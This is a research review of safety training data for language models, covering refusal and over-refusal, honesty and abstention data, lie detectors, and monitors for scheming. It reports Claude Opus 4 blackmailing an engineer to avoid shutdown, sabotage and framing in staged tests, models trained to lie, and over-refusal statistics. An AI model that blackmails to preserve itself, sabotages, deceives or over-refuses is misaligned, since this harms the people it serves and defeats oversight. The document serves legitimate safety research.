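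A model may relearn lost refusals more easily than it first learned them. In another experiment, the team trained models on safe replies, then on unsafe ones until their safety fell back to its original level, and then on safe replies again. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the models relearned. Even after its behaviour had returned to its starting point, Gemma-2-2B gave the old safe replies a higher probability than it had before any safety training. This may partly explain why a few safety examples can repair a model whose safety has been weakened by further fine-tuning.

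### Consistent behaviour and varied wording

Pham and colleagues found that a set works better if it always refuses harmful requests, while Huang and colleagues found that refusals work better if their wording varies. These findings are compatible, because a set can refuse every harmful request in different words. The refusals that Pham and colleagues selected were not copies of one sentence. Their sample refusal responds to a request for ways to steal from Starbucks. It mentions theft, explains why it is wrong and recommends getting things legally.

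A plan can specify the required response and its style as separate attributes. The required response is "refusal" in every plan with harmful intent, which a checker can enforce, and each style has a target share. The two attributes conflict only if changing the style changes the behaviour. A witty or poetic refusal might end up giving partial help, so a judge has to check the texts again after rewriting.

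The structure of a refusal matters as well as its style. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, took 256 examples from the set by Bianchi and colleagues and changed only the replies. Most of the originals had a refusal sentence followed by a reason. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B complied with requests after training on each version, with two tests of each kind:

| Training replies | Harmful requests | Harmless requests that sound harmful |
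|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence, then reason | 2%, 2% | 39%, 41% |
| Refusal sentence only | 3%, 2% | 48%, 44% |
| Reason only | 2%, 6% | 71%, 60% |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 4%, 5% | 80%, 72% |
| Reason only, in general terms | 3%, 2% | 66%, 60% |

Leaving out the refusal sentence greatly reduced over-refusal, with a small rise in harmful compliance on one test. On four sets of jailbreak prompts, the average rate of harmful compliance was about the same with the sentence (21%) as without it (20%). Using 15 different refusal sentences also reduced over-refusal, but less than leaving them out. A reason such as "counterfeiting money is illegal" helps a model connect the refusal to what the user asked for, whereas a standard apology can follow any request that contains an alarming word.

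Another option is to keep the standard refusal but put a short reflection on the request before it. *Think Before Refusal* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 200 safety examples in this format, along with 1,800 general examples. Llama-2-70B then answered 96% of harmless XSTest requests, compared with 64% after training on the refusals alone, and was just as safe.

### Trigger words and chat templates

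Requests can also contain patterns that a model uses as shortcuts. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied two of them in reasoning models. One is alarming words such as "exploit", which can trigger a refusal whatever the user wants. The other is the chat template, the markers a program puts around a request to show where the user's turn begins and ends. If every refusal in training follows the same markers, the model may learn to refuse only when they are present.

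To find trigger words, a program hides one token of a harmful request at a time and measures how much the probability of refusal changes. GPT-4o then writes a harmless request that contains the most influential words, and DeepSeek-R1 writes a helpful answer. To make the model depend less on the template, the team also trains it to give the same reply when the markers are hidden.

They tested these changes on a 7-billion-parameter model, using harmful requests from STAR-1:

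| Training | Attacks resisted | Average drop without the template | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 90.2% | 12.8 points | 48.7% |
| With harmless requests added | 85.9% | 14.4 points | 28.0% |
| With hidden templates | 91.1% | 4.8 points | 48.0% |
| Both | 86.1% | 3.6 points | 33.7% |

Each change mostly fixed the problem it was designed for. The harmless requests reduced over-refusal but not the dependence on the template, probably because they used the same template as the other examples. A set that looks varied can therefore fix one shortcut and leave another in place. Besides the template, developers can also vary the system prompts and tools.

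The choice of words mattered too. When the team built the harmless requests around random words, the model refused 35.3% of harmless requests and resisted only 80.2% of attacks. The paper's headline result, a cut of more than 58% in over-refusal, comes from reinforcement learning rather than the supervised training in the table.

### Pairing harmful requests with harmless ones

A checker can't measure over-refusal on the training set, because over-refusal is a property of the trained model, but it can make sure that each harmful request has a harmless partner. In an example from Kim and Kim, "How do I blow up a house?" and "How do I blow up a balloon?" share almost every word but need opposite responses, so a model can't get both right by reacting only to "blow up".

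Pairing each harmful request with a benign one is stricter than setting a target share of benign requests. Half the requests in a set could be benign, but if all the refusals are to code requests and all the helpful answers are to questions, the model learns to refuse code. In the refusal set from earlier sections, each of the 78 valid plans with harmful intent and a refusal has exactly one benign partner with the same domain, form and setting. If a developer draws 100 refusal plans and adds the partner of each, those three attributes have exactly the same proportions among the refusals as among the helpful answers, so none of them, alone or in combination, can predict whether to refuse.

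That guarantee covers only the attributes in the plan, so a judge still has to check that each finished partner really is harmless.

Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite each of the 1,000 harmful requests in STAR-1 as a similar but harmless one, and 915 of the rewrites passed a filter. Adding these to the training data raised the share of XSTest requests answered, averaged over two models, from 68.9% to 78.1%. The share of safe replies to harmful test requests fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

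Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, measured the same trade-off with harder requests. They took 5,000 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak and generated 64 replies to each with the model they wanted to train. Three classifiers voted on whether each reply was harmful. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 2,388 prompts drew both harmful and safe replies. They counted a prompt as harder the more often it drew harmful replies, and used one of the model's own safe replies to each prompt as the training target.

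The team trained on either the hardest half of these prompts or a random half. In the mixed versions, every harmful prompt alternated with a harmless one that looked like a jailbreak, such as an elaborate role-play with an innocent request. These were lookalikes in style, not partners of particular harmful prompts. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Training data | Attack success on WildJailbreak | Jailbreak-like harmless requests refused (two tests) | Plain harmless requests refused |
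|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4%, 20.2% | 4.5% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8%, 80.4% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6%, 74.3% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1% | 49.0%, 51.2% | 14.3% |
| Random half, mixed | 7.9% | 30.0%, 39.8% | 16.7% |

Without the harmless prompts, the model learned to refuse almost anything that looked like a jailbreak. Mixing them in undid much of this but let more attacks through. On another test, WildGuardMix, attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time after training on the random mixed set, up from 3.2% before training. A smaller model with 3 billion parameters had more trouble distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones that looked like jailbreaks. After mixed training, it still refused 52% to 73% of these harmless requests, compared with 14% to 22% before training.

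Training on the hardest prompts stopped more attacks than training on a random half, but in the mixed sets it also caused more over-refusal. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a wider range of difficulty teaches the model finer distinctions. Which set is better depends on how much over-refusal a developer will accept. If the model may refuse at most 40% of the jailbreak-like harmless requests on either test, only the random mixed set qualifies at 8 billion parameters, and none does at 3 billion.

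The way the team chose the harmless prompts may partly explain the remaining over-refusal. The team generated four replies to each prompt and kept the prompt only if the model answered at least once, because the training target had to be one of the model's own answers. This removed about 9% of the prompts, which were the ones the model refused most consistently and most needed to learn to answer. A person or a less cautious model could write the missing answers.

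## Honesty data: when the right answer depends on what the model knows

A person or another model can write missing answers for a refusal set, because a safe reply is safe whichever model learns from it. For honesty data, the writer must also consider what the model being trained knows. Suppose a training example pairs a question about the year of a minor treaty with the correct answer. This teaches a model to state what it knows if it already knows the year, but otherwise it teaches the model to give an exact date without any basis, which it may then do for other treaties. Changing the answer to "I don't know" suits a model that doesn't know the year but teaches one that does to hide its knowledge.

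The same example can be valid for one model and invalid for another, and no checker can tell which from the text alone. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) avoids this by using logic problems, some of which have no answer that follows from the information given. The right reply to those is the same for every model. For factual questions, though, the developer has to find out what the model knows before choosing the reply.

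### Estimating what a model knows

Two methods set the pattern for later work. *R-Tuning* (2023) finds the questions a model gets wrong, replaces their target replies with an admission of uncertainty, and trains the model on these together with the questions it gets right. Early LLaMA models trained this way were more accurate on the questions they answered than ordinary fine-tuned models, which answered everything. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) aims for a model that declines when it lacks the knowledge to answer, without becoming overly cautious about other questions.

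One answer can be a lucky guess or a slip, so many versions sample several:

1. The model answers each question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. A program or a judge compares each answer with a reference answer.
3. If enough of the answers are right, the correct answer becomes the training target. Otherwise the target is "I don't know".
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on the resulting pairs.

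A checker can enforce the rule in step 3 exactly, but the number it relies on is an estimate. Suppose a question counts as known if at least 8 of 10 answers are right. A model that is right half the time still passes with probability

(45 + 10 + 1) ÷ 1,024 ≈ 5.5%.

If a question counts as "known" when the model answers it correctly at least eight times out of ten, some questions that it gets right only half the time will pass. For those questions, 56 of the 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers have eight or more right, so about 5.5% pass. In a pool of 4,000 questions that the model gets right 90% of the time and 6,000 that it gets right half the time, about 3,720 of the first group and 328 of the second would pass. About 8% of the "known" examples would then teach the model to sound sure when it is as likely to be wrong as right.

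Other rules make different errors. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, test a strict variant of R-Tuning that keeps a question only if all ten answers are right or all ten are wrong. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *REIN*, sample 16 answers and treat the question as within the model's knowledge if even one is right. The table shows how often each rule would count a question as known:

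| How often the model is right | At least 8 of 10 | All 10 | At least 1 of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 81.5% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 67.8% | 10.7% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 93.0% | 34.9% | over 99.9% |

The strict rule almost never accepts a half-known question, but it rejects about two-thirds of the questions that the model answers correctly 90% of the time.

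REIN's rule is lenient because it is meant to stop a model from giving up on problems it could solve with a better attempt. It trains by reinforcement learning and rewards "I don't know" only if all 16 attempts fail. Even then, the model's true success rate could be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. With 64 attempts, that limit would fall to 4.6%. The rule also makes little sense where guessing is easy. On a yes-or-no question, a model guessing at random would get at least one of 16 attempts right in all but one in 65,536 cases, so the rule would almost never reward it for admitting ignorance.

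The method did well on school mathematics, where guessing rarely works. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with REIN answered 93.8% of the questions and got 90.6% of those right. Without the reward for "I don't know", it answered every question and got 85.2% right. It answered almost the same share of all questions correctly with the reward (85.0%) as without it, so the reward mostly led it to decline questions it would have got wrong.

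REIN also takes fresh samples throughout training, so its labels change as the model does. The labels in a fixed dataset describe the model before training and may become outdated if later training changes what it can answer.

### Borderline questions and the mix of replies

An and colleagues remove borderline questions with a simple classifier that predicts, from the model's internal activity, whether the model will answer correctly. They train the classifier on 10,000 trivia questions, then apply it to other questions and keep the quarter on which it is most confident. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on trivia. The reliability score is high only if the trained model answers the questions the original model could answer correctly and declines the rest.

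| Training questions | Reliability score |
|---|---|
| R-Tuning, no filter | 75.0 |
| R-Tuning, all ten answers right or all ten wrong | 76.2 |
| Quarter with the most confident predictions | 77.6 |
| Quarter with the least confident predictions | 73.2 |

Repeated sampling alone produced nearly half the gain and needs no access to the model's internals. When An and colleagues filtered more strictly, keeping only the 6% of questions with the highest confidence, the score fell to 68.1, which they attributed to having too little data.

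The share of "I don't know" replies is a soft constraint that involves a trade-off. An and colleagues varied this share in sets of 20,000 examples. With more real answers in the set, the trained model gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, because it declined less often. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a starting set with roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. A stronger model gets fewer factual questions wrong, so a developer needs harder ones to keep the same share.

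It is unclear how well training a model to admit ignorance carries over to new subjects. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that models trained to admit ignorance on encyclopedic questions about images also did so on science questions. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that such training generalises poorly across domains and that later fine-tuning can erode its effects.

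Training order can also matter when honesty data is combined with refusals of harmful requests. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), models trained on safety refusals first and "I don't know" replies second became much worse at answering questions they should have been able to answer. The opposite order taught both kinds of refusal without this loss.

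All these methods compare a model's answers with the truth, which doesn't quite test honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) treats honesty as agreement between what a model says and what it believes. By that standard, a model that firmly believes a wrong date is honest when it states that date, even though the usual way of building the data would make "I don't know" the target. A model can also know the right answer and say something else, and correcting that takes a different kind of data.

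### Training models to admit what they hide

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study that tested honesty techniques on a varied suite of dishonest models. One technique trained models on honest replies to questions about their own deception. The average rate of honest replies rose from 27% to 52% across five kinds of test unlike the training data, three of which used models trained to lie.

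The value of an honesty example depends on what the model would otherwise have said. A model that already names Paris as the capital of France learns nothing about honesty from an example that does the same. Developers therefore have to sample the model's replies first and look for dishonest ones, much as they usually look for gaps in the model's knowledge when building this kind of data.

Models trained to lie can also be poor tests of honesty. A model that has learned to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, shows that many existing test models fail this requirement. For most of the seven model families it surveys, there was only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. If a model didn't hold the belief, training that restores the true answer may be teaching it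 a fact rather than honesty.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using models that learned to mislead during ordinary development. Qwen3 models often make false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they have at least some of the knowledge. The team wrote 90 test questions on censored topics and collected over 1,500 facts that good answers might mention.

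They then fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on honesty data unrelated to those topics. In some sets, a system prompt told the assistant to deceive users, and the training reply disclosed this. In others, the training reply honestly answered a follow-up question about the assistant's earlier reply. For the larger model's version of one set, they kept only prompts that the model would have answered dishonestly by default. This left 6,258 examples, while the smaller model's version had no such filter and contained 10,000.

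The best set asked the assistant whether its previous reply was "fully honest and unbiased". Some of those replies were honest and others deceptive, so confessing every time would have been wrong. After training on this set, the smaller model revealed 73% of the facts over ten replies per question, up from 26%. None of those facts came from the training data.

Training the models on ordinary chat data, the Alpaca instruction set, also raised their honesty scores on censored topics. But the scores stayed about the same or fell when the training used Alpaca replies rewritten by DeepSeek-V3.2, another Chinese model.

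Casademunt and colleagues suggest several explanations: fine-tuning might undo the censorship, instruction data might encourage honesty, or the original Alpaca replies might carry non-Chinese values. The DeepSeek result counts against the idea that any fine-tuning is enough, since it came from the same questions with different replies.

A developer who compared an honesty set only with the untrained model could therefore credit honesty examples with a gain that ordinary chat would also have produced. A fair control has the same number of ordinary examples, with replies from the same source. Qwen3-32B generated the replies in the best honesty set, so the matching control would be Alpaca questions answered by Qwen3-32B. The paper's list of datasets doesn't include this control. Honesty data still did better than ordinary chat, but the comparison across all the datasets used only ten development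 questions.

### Training on wrong answers

Another useful control keeps the task and changes whether the answers are true. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* recommends training one model on true answers and another on false ones, to separate the effect of falsehood from the effect of the task. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, made a comparison of this kind. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on normal and deliberately bad versions of data in three fields, then measured honesty with MASK:

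| Training data | MASK test | Honesty score, normal data | Honesty score, bad data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Providing facts | 56.9 | 34.3 |
| Medical advice | Providing facts | 55.1 | 38.0 |
| Computer code | Disinformation | 71.2 | 36.8 |

MASK compares a model's statements under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. The lower scores therefore mean that the models contradicted their own beliefs more often, not only that they had learned false facts. The one exception was bad mathematics, which did not lower honesty on the disinformation test.

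A small share of bad data can make a model less honest. Hu and colleagues mixed wrong medical advice into Alpaca and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the result. With 1% bad data, honesty was 25% lower than in the untrained model and more than 30% lower than after training on Alpaca alone. Alpaca by itself must have raised honesty here too, which again shows why the untrained model is not a sufficient baseline. Llama's honesty fell by only 8% with the same share of bad data. In mixes with 5% to 20% bad data, scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming barely fell, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have missed the drop in honesty.

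Even finding no bad examples in a sample of 300 only just rules out a rate of 1%. However, the bad examples in this experiment were all wrong in the same field, and scattered mistakes might do less harm.

Results on a second benchmark, DeceptionBench, were less consistent. Llama's deception rate was 25.7% after training on Alpaca alone, 21.1% with 5% bad data, and 30.6% with 30% bad data. The benchmark appears to have about 180 usable items, which gives each rate a standard error of roughly 3 points, so much of this variation could be due to chance.

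### Generating dishonest replies for detectors

Developers sometimes want examples of dishonest replies to build a detector, but safety-trained models rarely produce them. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) tried to get such replies by changing a model's internal activity while it writes (*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*).

In the simplest of their four methods, a program runs 128 pairs of examples through the model, each with one bad reply and one good one. It averages the difference in internal activity between the two, which gives a list of numbers v, called a steering vector. As the model writes, the program changes its activity h at each step to

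h + λv,

where λ sets the strength of the steering. The team used this to generate four kinds of bad reply: unfaithful ones (which contradict or go beyond a source document), hallucinated, sycophantic and toxic.

Stronger steering generally made replies fit the target better but also less coherent and less varied. The team measured variety by how much a compression program could shrink a set of replies, since repetitive text shrinks more. Across four kinds of reply and two sizes of the OLMo-2 model, variety fell as steering grew stronger in seven of the eight combinations, with correlations as strong as −0.93. The exception was sycophancy on the smaller model.

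They then trained detectors. Each training set kept its original acceptable replies, and steered replies from the smaller model took the place of its bad ones. A detector trained on replies from a model that had simply been prompted to misbehave served as the baseline. With four methods and seven strengths, there were 28 steered sets for each kind of reply:

| Kind of bad reply | Steered sets that beat prompting |
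|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 19 of 28 |
| Sycophantic | 8 of 28 |
| Hallucinated | 2 of 28 |
| Toxic | 0 of 28 |

These runs steered every layer of the model. In 24 more runs, the team steered a single layer to produce unfaithful replies, and 12 of these beat prompting. In total, 41 of 136 configurations beat prompting, 31 of them for unfaithful replies. For the other three kinds, only 10 of 84 did. The best steered set beat prompting for three of the four kinds, but this comparison favors steering because it sets the best of at least 28 steering attempts against one prompting attempt.

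For both unfaithful and sycophantic replies, the training sets that best fit the target tended to produce worse detectors. This may be because very strong steering produces blatant, repetitive replies that have little in common with the subtle ones a detector has to catch.

Deshpande and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the strength with a combined measure, the harmonic mean of success (S), coherence (C) and diversity (D), each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

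3 ÷ (1/S + 1/C + 1/D).

The harmonic mean of success, coherence and diversity is low if any one of the three is low, unlike an ordinary average. A set that scores 0.9 for success, 0.9 for coherence and 0.1 for diversity has an ordinary average of 0.63, slightly better than a set that scores 0.6 on all three. But its harmonic mean is only 0.25, while the balanced set's is 0.6.

A developer can calculate the measure from replies to 100 prompts without training a detector, but it predicts detector performance only roughly. With a diversity score based on repeated word sequences, it correlated with detector performance at 0.43 for sycophantic replies and 0.27 for unfaithful ones. Without the diversity score, the correlations were 0.38 and −0.05. For unfaithful replies, coherence alone correlated more strongly than any of these combinations, at 0.60. The combined measure worked best in the single-layer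 runs, where the correlation was between 0.62 and 0.65.

Each detector's test examples also came from the same collection as its training data, which made the test easier than catching unfamiliar kinds of dishonesty. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned lie detectors barely beat models only prompted to look for lies when the cases were unfamiliar.

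## Broader safety training: Anthropic's Claude experiments and a mixed result from monitors

Like those lie detectors, a model trained to behave safely can fail in situations unlike its training examples. Nearly all of the harmlessness training data for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. Researchers then tested the models as agents that could read and send a fictional company's email. In one test, the emails showed that an engineer who was about to shut the model down was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs.

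Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training data that would fix this. They think safety training left a gap, which the model filled with what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

### Correct actions were not enough

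The team first tried training on situations that closely resembled the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of staged dilemmas in which an assistant has a strong goal and finds an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. The model responded to them, and a language-model judge kept only the transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation.

Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of these transcripts, or 30 million tokens, only reduced its average rate of misaligned behaviour from 22% to 15% across three tests: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

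The team then generated new responses with an extra instruction in the system prompt. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be open about uncertainty, reject deception, and object to unfair rules while leaving the final decision to people. The team removed the instruction before training, so the transcripts contained the reasoning but not the request for it. Training on these transcripts reduced misaligned behaviour to about 3%.

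Two sample transcripts show the difference. In the one without the instruction, an assistant that assesses ship damage considers sabotaging a rival system. It mostly discusses whether the rival endangers ships, and rejects sabotage at the end. In the one with the instruction, an assistant considers altering performance data. It identifies this as falsifying records, criticises how people measure its performance, and plans to raise the problem through proper channels. A judge that checks only whether the assistant went through with the misconduct would pass both.

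The first set probably taught the model little because the model had written it. Claude Sonnet 4 already behaved well in 78% of the tests, so many of the transcripts showed it doing what it would have done anyway. The team filtered both sets for the right action, so mistakes by the judge are unlikely to explain the gap. The amount of data is also unlikely to explain it, since the team got similar results when it repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts per set.

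### Advice about someone else's dilemma

Training on test-like data has another drawback. If a model learns to pass one kind of test, the test becomes a worse guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues therefore made a set in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. They call it "difficult advice", and produced it in six steps:

1. They divided Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave, into small sections.
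2. A model generated scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Claude drafted the prompt for each scenario.
4. Claude reviewed and improved the prompt, for example by removing background that a real user would not give.
5. Claude wrote a reply, with an extra instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Claude reread the whole exchange alongside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrote the reply to fit it better.

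In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defence should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to choose a number, because the people responsible for the grid know more about the risks. It suggests allowing fast automatic action where mistakes are easy to reverse, and asks whether anyone has fixed the cause of an earlier blackout.

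Training on the full set reduced misaligned behaviour to about 1%. Without step 4, the rate was 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Without step 6, it was 19%, hardly better than the 22% before training.

Even without step 6, the replies came from a model instructed to follow the constitution. A similar instruction had been enough to reach 3% with the staged dilemmas, but that data was closer to the tests and had about ten times as many tokens. For advice, the quality of the final reply mattered far more than the last improvements to the prompt.

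The difficult-advice set has only 3 million tokens. The team needed 85 million, about 28 times as many, to reach about 1% with staged dilemmas. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a broader automated assessment. *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account from Anthropic, reports that training on prompts very similar to the tests did not improve results on that assessment.

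The advice differs from the tests more in format than in subject. The pipeline that generated the advice started from a description of the behaviour Anthropic was worried about, an AI taking extreme action to advance its own interests. In many of the scenarios, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking rules or avoiding oversight. The result therefore shows that lessons about these choices can carry over from advice to action, but not that training on any varied set of moral questions would work as well.

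### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on non-conversational documents, some discussing the constitution and others telling stories about AI systems that behaved well. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the documents were not about the tests.

To make the documents varied, Claude listed about 100 types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and split them into several thousand subtypes. It then wrote documents of each subtype, revised them and scored them for consistency with the constitution. Like Simula's trees, this spreads the data over many categories but doesn't guarantee that every category produces usable text. Some instructions would be easy to check exactly. For example, the prompt asks Claude to avoid common names such as Chen and Sarah, and a program could reject any document that contains one.

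Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut misaligned behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories described the thoughts of characters who set boundaries or stayed calm in difficult conversations. The team does not know whether those details matter or whether any stories about kind, ethical AI would work as well.

The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training also targeted harmlessness. Ordinary training may weaken them. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, took two published Qwen3-32B models with similar safety training and continued training them on harmless general examples. The model that had only been fine-tuned lost up to 88% of its improvement on tests of harmful actions by agents, while the one that had first trained on documents lost up to 39%. These figures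 come from a single run.

### Varying the setting while keeping the request

None of those comparisons isolates the effect of variety, because the replies changed too. Kutasov and colleagues tested it more directly with reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies instead of supplying them. They started with harmful requests and jailbreak attempts on many topics, most with a short system prompt or none. They then made new versions of some of these by adding tool definitions and more varied, complex system prompts, while keeping the user's request the same.

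The new versions were still very different from the tests, because the tools were never useful for the request and a person was always talking to the model. Mixing the new versions with the simple chats made the model improve slightly but significantly faster on the staged dilemmas. The results appear as curves, without exact figures in the text.

A developer could give a refusal set the same kind of variety by adding system prompts and tools as attributes of each plan. Each harmful request and its harmless partner should then share a system prompt and tools, just as they share a harm domain, form and setting.

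But the new versions added tools and system prompts together, so the experiment does not show which helped. Some of the system prompts were also meant to make the harmful request seem acceptable, which made the examples harder as well as more varied. A cleaner test would add equally difficult system prompts to both sets, repeating a few in one set and using many different ones in the other.

### Variety, quality and content

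The comparisons in the Claude experiments differ in how well they isolate a cause:

| Change | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Added reasoning about values | Type of dilemma and the decision to resist | 15% to 3% misaligned |
| Rewrote the advice | Method of producing the prompts | 19% to about 1% misaligned |
| Used advice instead of staged dilemmas | Little: prompts, replies and size all changed | About 1% with 1/28 of the tokens |
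| Added tools and varied system prompts | User requests | Slightly faster improvement |

The largest gains came from rewriting the replies, but rewriting can make a reply clearer, more thoughtful and more faithful to the constitution at the same time. To test whether the stated values caused the gains, the team would have needed a control with equally long and careful replies about something else.

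A small experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy shows why such a control matters. They trained Qwen3-4B to put its final answers to math problems in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects. After training on examples alone, it boxed 10.3% of its answers. When every training reply began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its answers, it boxed 94.5%. When the replies began with an irrelevant sentence instead, it still boxed 62.5%, and they could not explain why.

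They also found evidence that the content of the training data matters. In a dataset of advice about animals, they kept the practical recommendations but replaced the moral reasons with ordinary ones, such as convenience. Models trained on this version showed less concern for animals on new questions than models trained on the original.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) compared giving reasons for rules with adding more rules. They wrote three policies with the same five core rules. The first contained only those rules, the second also explained the reasons for each rule, and the third added more detailed rules and was as long as the second. They trained Qwen models on documents about each policy and then on example conversations. Both longer policies reduced misaligned behaviour. Qwen2.5 twisted the policy to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases with the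 core rules alone, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. This comparison is stronger evidence for including reasons than the Claude results, because the two longer policies were the same length.

Kutasov and colleagues do not present their methods as a complete solution, and they do not expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. Their tests cover a limited set of situations, and most of their experiments used small or mid-sized Claude models. Other companies' models might respond differently, and the team cannot fully explain why some of the methods work. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that newly designed scenarios still led later Claude models to take unauthorised actions.

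### When valid examples leave the lesson open

A set of correct examples can be consistent with several rules, and the model may learn the wrong one. Li and colleagues showed this with preferences about cheese. They trained one Llama model on documents that attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and another on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. They then trained both models on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first model favoured cheaper options in art and transport, while the second favoured pro-American political positions.

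Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how easily a few examples can change what a model learns. Their models choose which of five ships to send on a trade route, and can either follow a fictional charter or maximise profit. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens that included documents about following the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

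They then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with examples of choosing profit over the charter. The trained model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It retained its knowledge of the charter and stated a preference for following rules about as often as before, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change.

Every example in the original set would pass both a checker for "this choice follows the charter" and a checker for "this choice maximises profit". The other 98% of the examples didn't show which rule should win in a conflict, so it makes sense that a few clear cases had so much influence. The effect of a safety set should be harder to reverse if the set has many clear cases that favour the intended rule. To create them, a developer can list the wrong rules a model might learn and write plans in which each one gives a different answer from the intended rule.

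Descriptions alone were a poor substitute for such cases. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of five of the charter's seven rules. Documents about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Removing demonstrations of those two rules from the documents reduced the gains.

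Filtering may not remove an unwanted behaviour either. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports experiments that trained a Gemini model on replies to 10,000 prompts. The model blackmailed people in a staged test if the replies came from another Gemini model, but not if they were the prompts' original replies. About 540 of the prompts had led to role-play. Using the original replies for those prompts removed the blackmail, but dropping the prompts changed it very little. The remaining Gemini replies apparently still encouraged blackmail, and dropping prompts did not add better replies in place of those removed.

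Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, used several methods to find the training examples most responsible for habits such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the 10% or 25% of examples ranked most responsible usually worked no better than removing examples at random, with refusal the main exception. Filtering also worked when they mixed bad financial advice with ordinary chats. A language-model judge found 97% of the bad examples, and removing the ones it flagged cut misaligned answers from 18.7% to zero. This suggests that filters are most useful when a recognisable group of examples causes the problem. Anthropic researchers reported in October 2026 that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

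### Training monitors on more kinds of failure

Varied training data can also matter for a monitor, a classifier that flags unsafe behaviour in conversations. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained monitors on 85,164 labelled conversations that left out seven kinds of failure. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations. A monitor based on Gemma 2 9B flagged 91% of unsafe conversations like those in its training data, but an average of 31% across the seven unfamiliar kinds.

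They then added some of the missing kinds to the training data. A simple before-and-after comparison could be misleading because some kinds resemble each other. For example, in one kind an assistant lies about a failed tool call, and in another it secretly uses a tool. Training on either helps with the other, but this may show only that the two are similar.

To separate that effect from a benefit of variety, Feng and colleagues compared two arrangements. For a test on scheming, in which the assistant plans to pursue a hidden harmful goal, they work like this:

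- In the "union" arrangement, there are six monitors. Each trains on the original data plus one of the other six kinds of failure. A scheming conversation counts as caught if any of the six flags it.
- In the "all-but-one" arrangement, a single monitor trains on the original data plus all six other kinds.

Both arrangements use the same six kinds of failure, and neither includes scheming. If the single monitor does better, learning the six kinds together must have helped in a way that learning them separately did not. The table shows the share of each kind that the Gemma 2 9B monitors caught:

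| Unfamiliar failure | Original data | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
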